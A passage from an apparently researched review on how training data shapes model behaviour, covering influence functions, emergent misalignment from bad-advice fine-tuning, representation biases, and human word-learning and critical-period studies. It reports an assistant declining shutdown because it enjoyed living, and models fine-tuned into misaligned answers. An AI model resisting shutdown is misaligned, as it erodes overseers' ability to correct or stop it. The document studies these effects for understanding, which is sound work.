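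- They treated the layers as independent and described each layer's curvature with two much smaller matrices, a method called EK-FAC.
- They included only some of the weights, leaving out the attention heads.
- They searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

Grosse and colleagues explain that, with these changes, the result roughly estimates the effect of giving the finished model a little more training on one example while keeping its weights and other outputs nearly the same, not the effect of retraining the model from the beginning. They therefore expect the method to miss cases in which an example helped to build a new mechanism or reorganise the model's representation. This seriously limits its use for studying how early data shaped the features that later training relies on.

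In one test of the method, an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 training passages that most influenced the answer shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with his human crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Influence was also spread over many passages, which suggests that the model was not simply repeating one of them. Grosse and colleagues interpret such answers as imitation of characters in the training text, not as the product of sophisticated planning.

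They also found that a training passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the estimated influence fell almost to zero. A document can therefore contain a fact but contribute little to an answer that requires the fact in the reverse order.

### Checking the estimates

A plausible list of influential passages does not prove that those passages caused the behaviour. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of pretraining data did not explicitly verify that high-scoring examples had the property in question. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame approximation errors, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged and, more fundamentally,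 the fact that a change in a model's weights need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of deleting or reweighting data.

The best check is to retrain the model without the examples in question, but this takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applied influence functions to grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours for retraining alone. Retraining is more practical for fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on emergent misalignment and retrained models on the filtered data. It found that examples within one category of bad data varied in how harmful they were.

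In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured how large these differences are. They fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 with seven billion weights on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, estimated each example's influence on misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and retrained the model on different subsets. Each result is an average of 12 runs.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers (%) |
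|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45 |
| The 20% with most influence | about 40 |
| The 20% with least influence | almost 55 |

Influence scores therefore identified examples with different effects. When the team divided the data by score into ten equal groups and trained a model on each, groups with higher scores generally caused more misalignment, so the ranking was informative in the middle as well as at the ends. But removing a fifth of the data made only a modest difference, because the remaining examples were more than enough to cause misalignment. A random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as the full set.

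The scores also worked better than selecting examples by how harmful they were. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful barely changed the result. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting data by these traits worked less well than using the scores. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential. Some examples may be more influential partly because they teach the bad advice itself more strongly. A model trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for one trained on the full dataset.

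### Small models as stand-ins

Developers often test data on a small model, assuming the result will hold for a large one, as the Olmo 3 team did when choosing its mixture. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) checked this by training models of several sizes on ten datasets. The ranking of datasets from a model with 57 million weights closely matched the ranking from one with 760 million, although the small model used 175 times less computation. This was true even on some tests where the small model's answers were no better than guesses, because its loss still showed which data helped.

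The match was weaker on two tests of factual question answering, especially for the smallest model, which used 370 times less computation. When the researchers used small models to select data for the large one, the benefit began to shrink once the small model used about a quarter of the large model's computation. Small models therefore seem reliable for rough comparisons between datasets but less so for detailed choices.

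Influence scores from one model are an unreliable guide to why another model behaves in a particular way. In Grosse and colleagues' shutdown example, the passages that influenced the small model were quite different from those that influenced the large one. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from one model worked less well for filtering another model's data. Most correlations between different models' scores were 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice, but some were negative on career and educational advice. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so the disagreement between models was not just chance.

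These findings are compatible because Khaddaj and colleagues compared average losses after training on whole datasets, within one family of models. A dataset can help two models for different reasons, so the same dataset can be better for both even if individual documents affect them differently. In Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments with photographs, attribution to individual examples was weak at every model size. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of retrained networks was 0.21 at best, and using a network 1,000 times smaller to make the predictions lowered it only to 0.19.

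### The easiest features to see

The strongest patterns in a model's activity are not necessarily the most important, which is a further problem for every method that reads this activity. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with their small network that learned an easy feature and a hard one equally well. The easy feature explained more than 50% of the variation in the network's activity just before its output, and the hard one only about 5%.

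Researchers often study a network's activity by keeping only its largest principal components, the directions along which the activity varies most. In one network, the two largest components were enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but identifying the hard feature better than chance took at least four. Someone who plotted only the first two would see two neat clusters and might conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

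The weak pattern also affected the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues found the direction associated with each feature and changed the network's activity along it. This reversed the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one.

Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Networks trained on the same hard tasks sometimes looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy features, because each encoded the hard features differently. Researchers compare AI models with brains using the same kind of analysis, so a close match could just mean that both represent the simplest features strongly.

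Data selection also affects how easily features can be found inside a model. When one feature was present in half of the training examples and an equally difficult one in a tenth, the rarer feature explained less of the network's activity, even though the network had learned both almost perfectly. A filter that makes a subject rarer could therefore make it harder to find inside the model, even if the subject still affects the model's behaviour. The bias was reversed in some image networks, which represented shape more strongly than colour although colour was easier to learn.

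Newer tools can have the same problem. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It is trained to reconstruct the activity as accurately as possible, which favors capturing the strongest patterns. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that reconstructing one dominant pattern accurately can hide large errors in everything else. Choosing the features whose removal had the largest effect did not solve this, because many of them only helped to reconstruct the dominant pattern and changed with the random seed. Handling that pattern separately made the important features more reproducible.

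The same concern applies to the persona experiment. Nadaf chose the directions in which the reckless and cautious descriptions differed most. The random control subspace had the same number of dimensions but may have accounted for a different share of the model's activity. The difference in effects may therefore partly reflect how much activity each intervention removed, and Nadaf did not run a control matched for this. A weaker pattern that also contributes to misalignment could also have gone unnoticed.

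## How people learn from chosen examples

People also have to generalise from a few examples that fit many rules. A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "dog" could take the word to mean Dalmatians, dogs, animals or spotted things. Psychologists have found that how people choose between such meanings depends on how the examples came about. A learner can reasonably draw one conclusion from examples a teacher picked and another from the same examples met by chance.

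### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, model a learner who gives each possible meaning a probability. Their model uses the *size principle*, which comes from a framework that Tenenbaum developed with Thomas Griffiths and others. Suppose that each example is a random draw from the category $h$ that the word names, and that this category contains $|h|$ objects. The probability of seeing $n$ particular examples is then

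$$\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

if the category contains all of them, and zero if it doesn't.

Suppose there are 100 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians, and someone points to three Dalmatians and calls each one a "fep". If "fep" means Dalmatian, the probability of these three examples is (1/10)³, or one in a thousand. If it means dog, the probability is (1/100)³, or one in a million. The examples therefore favour "Dalmatian" by 1,000 to 1, although both meanings fit them. Xu and Tenenbaum describe this as noticing a suspicious coincidence, since it would be odd to see only Dalmatians if every dog were a fep.

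The learner's expectations matter too. Suppose that, before seeing any examples, the learner thinks a new word is 20 times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian". After one Dalmatian, "dog" is still twice as likely, but after three, "Dalmatian" is 50 times as likely. A learner needs some such expectations to generalise. If every possible set of objects were equally plausible as a meaning, the best guess would always be the set of only the examples, because that is the smallest set that contains them.

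The calculation changes if the examples weren't drawn from the category. Suppose the learner points to three dogs that happen to be Dalmatians, asks whether each is a fep, and hears "yes" every time. Every answer would be "yes" under either meaning, so the examples favour neither. Psychologists call this *weak sampling*, and they call drawing examples from the category *strong sampling*.

A learner who wrongly assumes strong sampling can infer the wrong meaning for a word. A speaker who owns only Dalmatians would point to Dalmatians whatever "fep" meant, so the absence of other dogs would not be evidence about the word's meaning. A filter that removes most kinds of dog from a training set creates the same problem.

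### Learning made-up words

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the idea with adults and with children aged three and four. Participants helped a puppet who spoke another language. They saw one or three objects with a new name, such as "fep", and then decided which other objects had the same name. The objects were animals, vegetables and vehicles. The table uses dogs as an example, but its figures are averages over all three kinds of object.

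| Objects given the new name | Adults: other dogs (%) | Adults: other animals (%) | Children: other dogs (%) | Children: other animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76 | 9 | 40 | 17 |
| Three dogs of the same breed | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Three different breeds of dog | 91 | 4 | 75 | 8 |
| Three different animals | 91 | 87 | 88 | 62 |

After one example, adults usually extended the word to other breeds. After three examples of one breed, they mostly stopped, although none of the new examples ruled out the broader meaning. Children showed the same pattern but were less ready to extend a word to other breeds after one example. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults' preference for the middle level may come from long experience with how people use words.

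The experiment behind the children's results in the table controlled for how often children heard the word. In the one-object condition, the researcher named the same object three times, so children heard the word as often as when they saw three objects. A learner who only counted how often the word occurred with each feature would have no reason to respond differently in the two conditions, because every fep was both a dog and a member of its breed.

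Researchers disputed why people generalised less from three examples. In Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments, people could see all three examples at once. Spencer, Perone and colleagues argued in 2011 that seeing similar objects together draws attention to their shared details, which could produce the effect without reasoning about coincidences. When they showed the examples one at a time, for a second each, the effect reversed.

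Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, reproduced both results in 12 online experiments with 50 adults each. They found that the two teams had also asked their questions in different orders. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more narrowly people generalised from three examples than from one. A negative number means they generalised more broadly from three.

| | One-example questions first | Three-example questions first |
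|---|---|---|
| Examples shown together | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| Examples shown one at a time | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

The effect was therefore large in both formats, as long as the one-example questions came first. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had seen three Dalmatians treated the next one as a fourth example. That would fit the size principle, but it is a little surprising that the same thing happened when the fourth Dalmatian had a different name.

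Timing still seems to matter. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed these data using only each person's first block of questions, which earlier questions could not have affected. People inferred narrower meanings from three examples than from one and, as a separate effect, generalised more broadly when they saw the examples one at a time. The size principle does not account for timing. It also predicts that six Dalmatians should be far more convincing than three, but Spencer and colleagues found no significant difference when they doubled the number of examples shown one at a time.

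Caplan proposes that people build a word's meaning from the features they notice and revise it only when they need to. Features shared by several objects in view are more likely to become part of the meaning, so seeing three Dalmatians side by side leads to a narrow meaning. On this account, people can behave as the size principle predicts without comparing the probabilities of many possible meanings. This is partly compatible with Xu and Tenenbaum's model, which they present as an account of what people infer, not of the mental steps involved.

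### Who picked the examples

A better test of sampling assumptions keeps the examples the same and changes who picks them. In another 2007 study, Xu and Tenenbaum showed people an object with a new name. Then either a teacher who knew the word pointed out two more examples, or the learner picked two more and was told they were correct. All three objects belonged to the same narrow category in both conditions. People gave the word a narrower meaning when the teacher had picked the examples, as the size principle predicts. This is harder to explain by the objects' shared features alone, because the objects were alike in both conditions.

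The original effect in adults was very large, about 1.5 standard deviations, but it came from only 14 people. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), repeated the study five times, once in person and four times online. All five results were in the expected direction, and two were statistically significant, including the one from the largest study, which began with 500 people. Combining these results with the original ones for adults and children gave an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the original effect in adults.

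The true effect may be somewhat larger. Lewis and Frank had to exclude learners who picked objects outside the narrow category, because they would have seen different examples from everyone else. This affected only the learner condition, and it may have removed the people most inclined to consider a broad meaning. Still, people do seem to consider who chose the examples, though less strongly and reliably than the first study suggested.

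### What a teacher leaves out

A teacher does more than draw examples at random from the right category. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, assume that a helpful teacher picks the demonstration most likely to lead the learner to the truth, and that the learner knows this. In their model,

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h), \qquad P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)$$

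where $d$ is the demonstration and $h$ is a possible truth about the world. Each equation depends on the other, so the researchers start with a learner who makes no assumptions about the teacher and then apply the two equations in turn.

Suppose that a toy either only squeaks or both squeaks and lights up, and that a child considers these equally likely. If the child discovers the squeak by accident, the odds stay even. If a teacher demonstrates only the squeak, the child has evidence that the toy does nothing else, because a teacher would probably have shown the light too. Suppose the teacher chooses each demonstration in proportion to how strongly it would lead the child to believe the truth. If the toy does both, showing both functions would raise that belief to 100%, while showing only the squeak would leave it at 50%, so the teacher would show only the squeak one time in three. If the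 toy only squeaks, the teacher would always show just that. The child's belief that the toy only squeaks should therefore rise to 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 75%. Repeating the calculation with the updated belief gives 83%, then 88%, approaching certainty.

To test this, Bonawitz and colleagues gave 85 children aged four to six a toy built from plastic pipes. It had a squeaker, a hidden light, a pad that played music and a mirror inside a tube. In the teaching condition, an adult said she would show how the toy worked and demonstrated the squeaker. In another condition, she did the same but broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. In a third, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and in a fourth, she didn't demonstrate anything. She then invited every child to play and figure out how the toy worked.

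| | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Share of play on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 119 | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Teaching interrupted | 180 | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Squeak found by accident | 133 | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

The taught children explored less and discovered fewer of the toy's other functions. The most informative comparison is with the interrupted group, who received the same friendly attention and demonstration but had less reason to think the demonstration was complete. These interrupted children behaved more like the children who had been taught nothing. Some gaps are small. In the first minute, for example, the taught children tried 3.2 kinds of action and the interrupted group tried 3.8. The statistical tests compared the taught group with the other groups combined, so they are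 weaker evidence about any single pair.

In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after watching an adult teach another adult. This fits the model, because a teacher would choose a different demonstration for a learner with different knowledge. Teaching therefore helps children learn what the teacher shows them, but they may discover less for themselves.

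### Whether networks draw the same inference

A network can follow the size principle only if its training goal penalises broad categories. Suppose a network receives the word "fep" and has to predict which dog comes next. If it spreads its probability evenly over all 100 dogs, its loss on each example is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. If it spreads its probability evenly over only the 10 Dalmatians, its loss on each Dalmatian is 2.3. After three Dalmatians, the total losses differ by 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, and the size principle favours the narrower category by the same factor of 1,000.

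Now suppose the network receives a picture of the dog and has to predict its name. "All dogs are feps" and "all Dalmatians are feps" both predict the right name for every Dalmatian, so both have zero loss. More Dalmatians would not help the network choose between them. A single Labrador labeled "not a fep" would, but the engineer would have to include one.

A language model is trained to predict all of its pretraining text, but the penalty for the broader meaning of "fep" depends on word order. If a text introduces feps and then describes Dalmatians, the model predicts the description better when it treats "fep" as meaning "Dalmatian". If the text describes a Dalmatian and then calls it a fep, the narrow and broad meanings predict the word "fep" equally well. Fine-tuning examples usually have the second form, because the request comes before the answer and engineers often calculate the loss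 only on the answer.

This may help explain why Gemini asked for clarification about "What is 1+1?" after Google DeepMind trained it only on unclear requests. A person who saw a teacher ask for clarification a thousand times, always after an unclear request, would probably suspect that the lack of clarity mattered. But training a model only to produce the answers does not penalize it for learning the broader rule "always ask".

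People seem able to learn with or without treating missing examples as evidence. English speakers say "give the library a book" but not "donate the library a book", and children learn such restrictions although adults rarely point them out. *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2009) compared two kinds of learner on such problems. A *generative* learner estimates which sentences speakers produce, so it can treat a sentence's absence as evidence that the sentence is ungrammatical. A *discriminative* learner learns only to separate good sentences from bad ones, so it learns little from a sentence's absence. People's results matched one kind or the other, depending on how the researchers presented the problem. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths,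 2016) found the same flexibility in further experiments with artificial languages.

A trained language model might also make this inference from examples in its prompt, without further training. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) tested five models with lists of numbers or cities. A person given Austin, Dallas and Houston would suspect that the category is Texan cities rather than all American cities. The models showed no strong sign of this inference when they answered directly, but some did when the researchers had them consider the possible categories first.

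Even a network that predicts its inputs learns only which examples tend to appear, not why someone chose them. It needs other information to tell whether a teacher picked an example or a filter let it through. Most training examples lack such information, but it can have a large effect when present. Training on the same insecure code caused much less misalignment when the user in the examples asked for the code for a security course.

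### Critical periods in animals and people

The timing of examples can matter as well as their choice. The best-known evidence of a critical period in animals comes from experiments that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began publishing in 1963. They sewed one of a kitten's eyes shut for its first few months. After they opened the eye, the kitten behaved as if blind in it, and few cells in the visual part of its brain responded to that eye. Months of closure had no such effect in adult cats. In 1970, they reported that kittens were most vulnerable between the fourth and eighth weeks, when closing an eye for three or four days could do clear damage, and that the vulnerability disappeared at around three months.

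Closing both eyes damaged these cells less than Hubel and Wiesel had expected from the results for one eye. A closed eye therefore loses its connections partly because the other eye takes them over. Kleinman and colleagues found similar competition in their artificial two-pathway network, so competition alone can produce some of the effect without any biology.

The evidence on second languages is harder to interpret, because researchers can't assign the age at which people move abroad. Johnson and Newport (1989), in *Critical Period Effects in Second Language Learning*, tested the English grammar of 46 Korean and Chinese speakers who had moved to the United States. Those who arrived by the age of seven did as well as native speakers. Among those who arrived between then and about puberty, scores were steadily lower the later they arrived. Among those who arrived after puberty, scores varied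 widely and had little to do with age of arrival.

*A Critical Period for Second Language Acquisition* (Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker, 2018) used an online grammar quiz taken by about 670,000 people to estimate that the ability to learn grammar stays high until about age 17 and then drops. *Critical Period Claim Revisited* later reanalysed the same data and argued for a steadier decline that differs between kinds of learner. People who start later also tend to have less practice, different schooling and a more established first language, so a drop in test scores need not mean the brain has become less able to learn.

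Language models allow a cleaner test because researchers can control when each language appears. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*. Their models learned a second language no worse when its text came later. The models also lost much of their first language when its text stopped, whereas people who move abroad after childhood usually keep theirs. The models became more like people when the researchers penalized changes to the existing weights from partway through training.

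This suggests that learning one language does not by itself prevent learning another, and that people's difficulty may come from a change in the brain's ability to learn. It is consistent with how Plantinga and colleagues' speech models recovered after a switch of language. It does not show that networks in general lack critical periods, since blurred photographs did lasting damage to image networks.

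### Starting small

Children begin with short memories and hear many simple sentences, which could help them learn language. Jeffrey Elman tested this idea in *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (1993). He trained small recurrent networks to predict the next word in artificial sentences, some with relative clauses, as in "boys who the dog chases run". To predict "run" rather than "runs", a network has to remember that the subject was "boys".

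Networks that saw the full mixture of sentences from the start failed to learn the task. They succeeded when Elman started with only simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. They also succeeded with the full mixture when he limited their memory, at first by wiping it after every three or four words. He proposed that children's early limits might similarly help them by letting them master simple patterns before they face complicated ones. If so, adults might struggle with a new language partly because they take in too much at once.

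Rohde and Plaut (1999) could not reproduce the advantage. In *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*, they trained similar networks and found that those given the full language from the beginning learned it well. Starting with simple sentences usually hurt learning, and hurt it more when they made the language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs. Such restrictions help a network tell which words belong together across a clause. Rohde and Plaut attributed Elman's original failure partly to his training settings, such as very small starting weights.

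Their result agrees with the grammar experiments by Qin and colleagues, in which complicated sentences, not simple ones, led networks to learn the hierarchical rule. A network that starts with simple sentences may learn to rely on neighbouring words and then have to unlearn this. But the question is not entirely settled, since starting with short sentences did help El-Naggar and colleagues' recurrent networks with very long ones. We can't conclude from either result whether a short memory helps children, because their brains differ from these networks in far more than memory.

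### How far the comparison goes

People and networks are most comparable in how early experience shapes later categories. Werker and Tees (1984) found that babies in English-speaking homes could distinguish pairs of Hindi consonants at six to eight months, although English-speaking adults found this hard. By ten to twelve months, most could no longer do so, because they had learned to ignore a difference that English doesn't use. Yang and Park's transformers had a similar problem when their early training gave them a poor map of the cities.

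Children learn from far fewer words than language models do, which weakens the comparison. By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while Olmo 3's pretraining text was tens of thousands of times as long. A child who has heard a word only a few times has to rely heavily on expectations and on guesses about the speaker. A language model often gets more examples, although it faces the same problem when fine-tuning uses only a few hundred.

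People also choose much of their own experience. In a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, pairs of kittens saw light only while attached to the same carousel. One kitten walked and the other rode in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements by sight, although the other caught up after a few days of moving freely. A model in pretraining is more like the kitten in the basket, because it doesn't choose what it reads next. Reinforcement learning is closer to walking, since the model learns from the results of its own answers, but people still choose the prompts and the reward.

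The last difference is that biological changes in an animal's brain limit how easily connections can form as it grows up. Researchers can partly reverse these changes. Pizzorusso and colleagues (2002) dissolved some of the molecular mesh around nerve cells in adult rats, and closing one eye then altered the rats' visual responses as it would in young animals. A network has no such timetable unless engineers build one, for example by lowering the learning rate or by adding a penalty, as Constantinescu and colleagues did. Without one, a network can still become harder to teach because of its design and what it has already learned.
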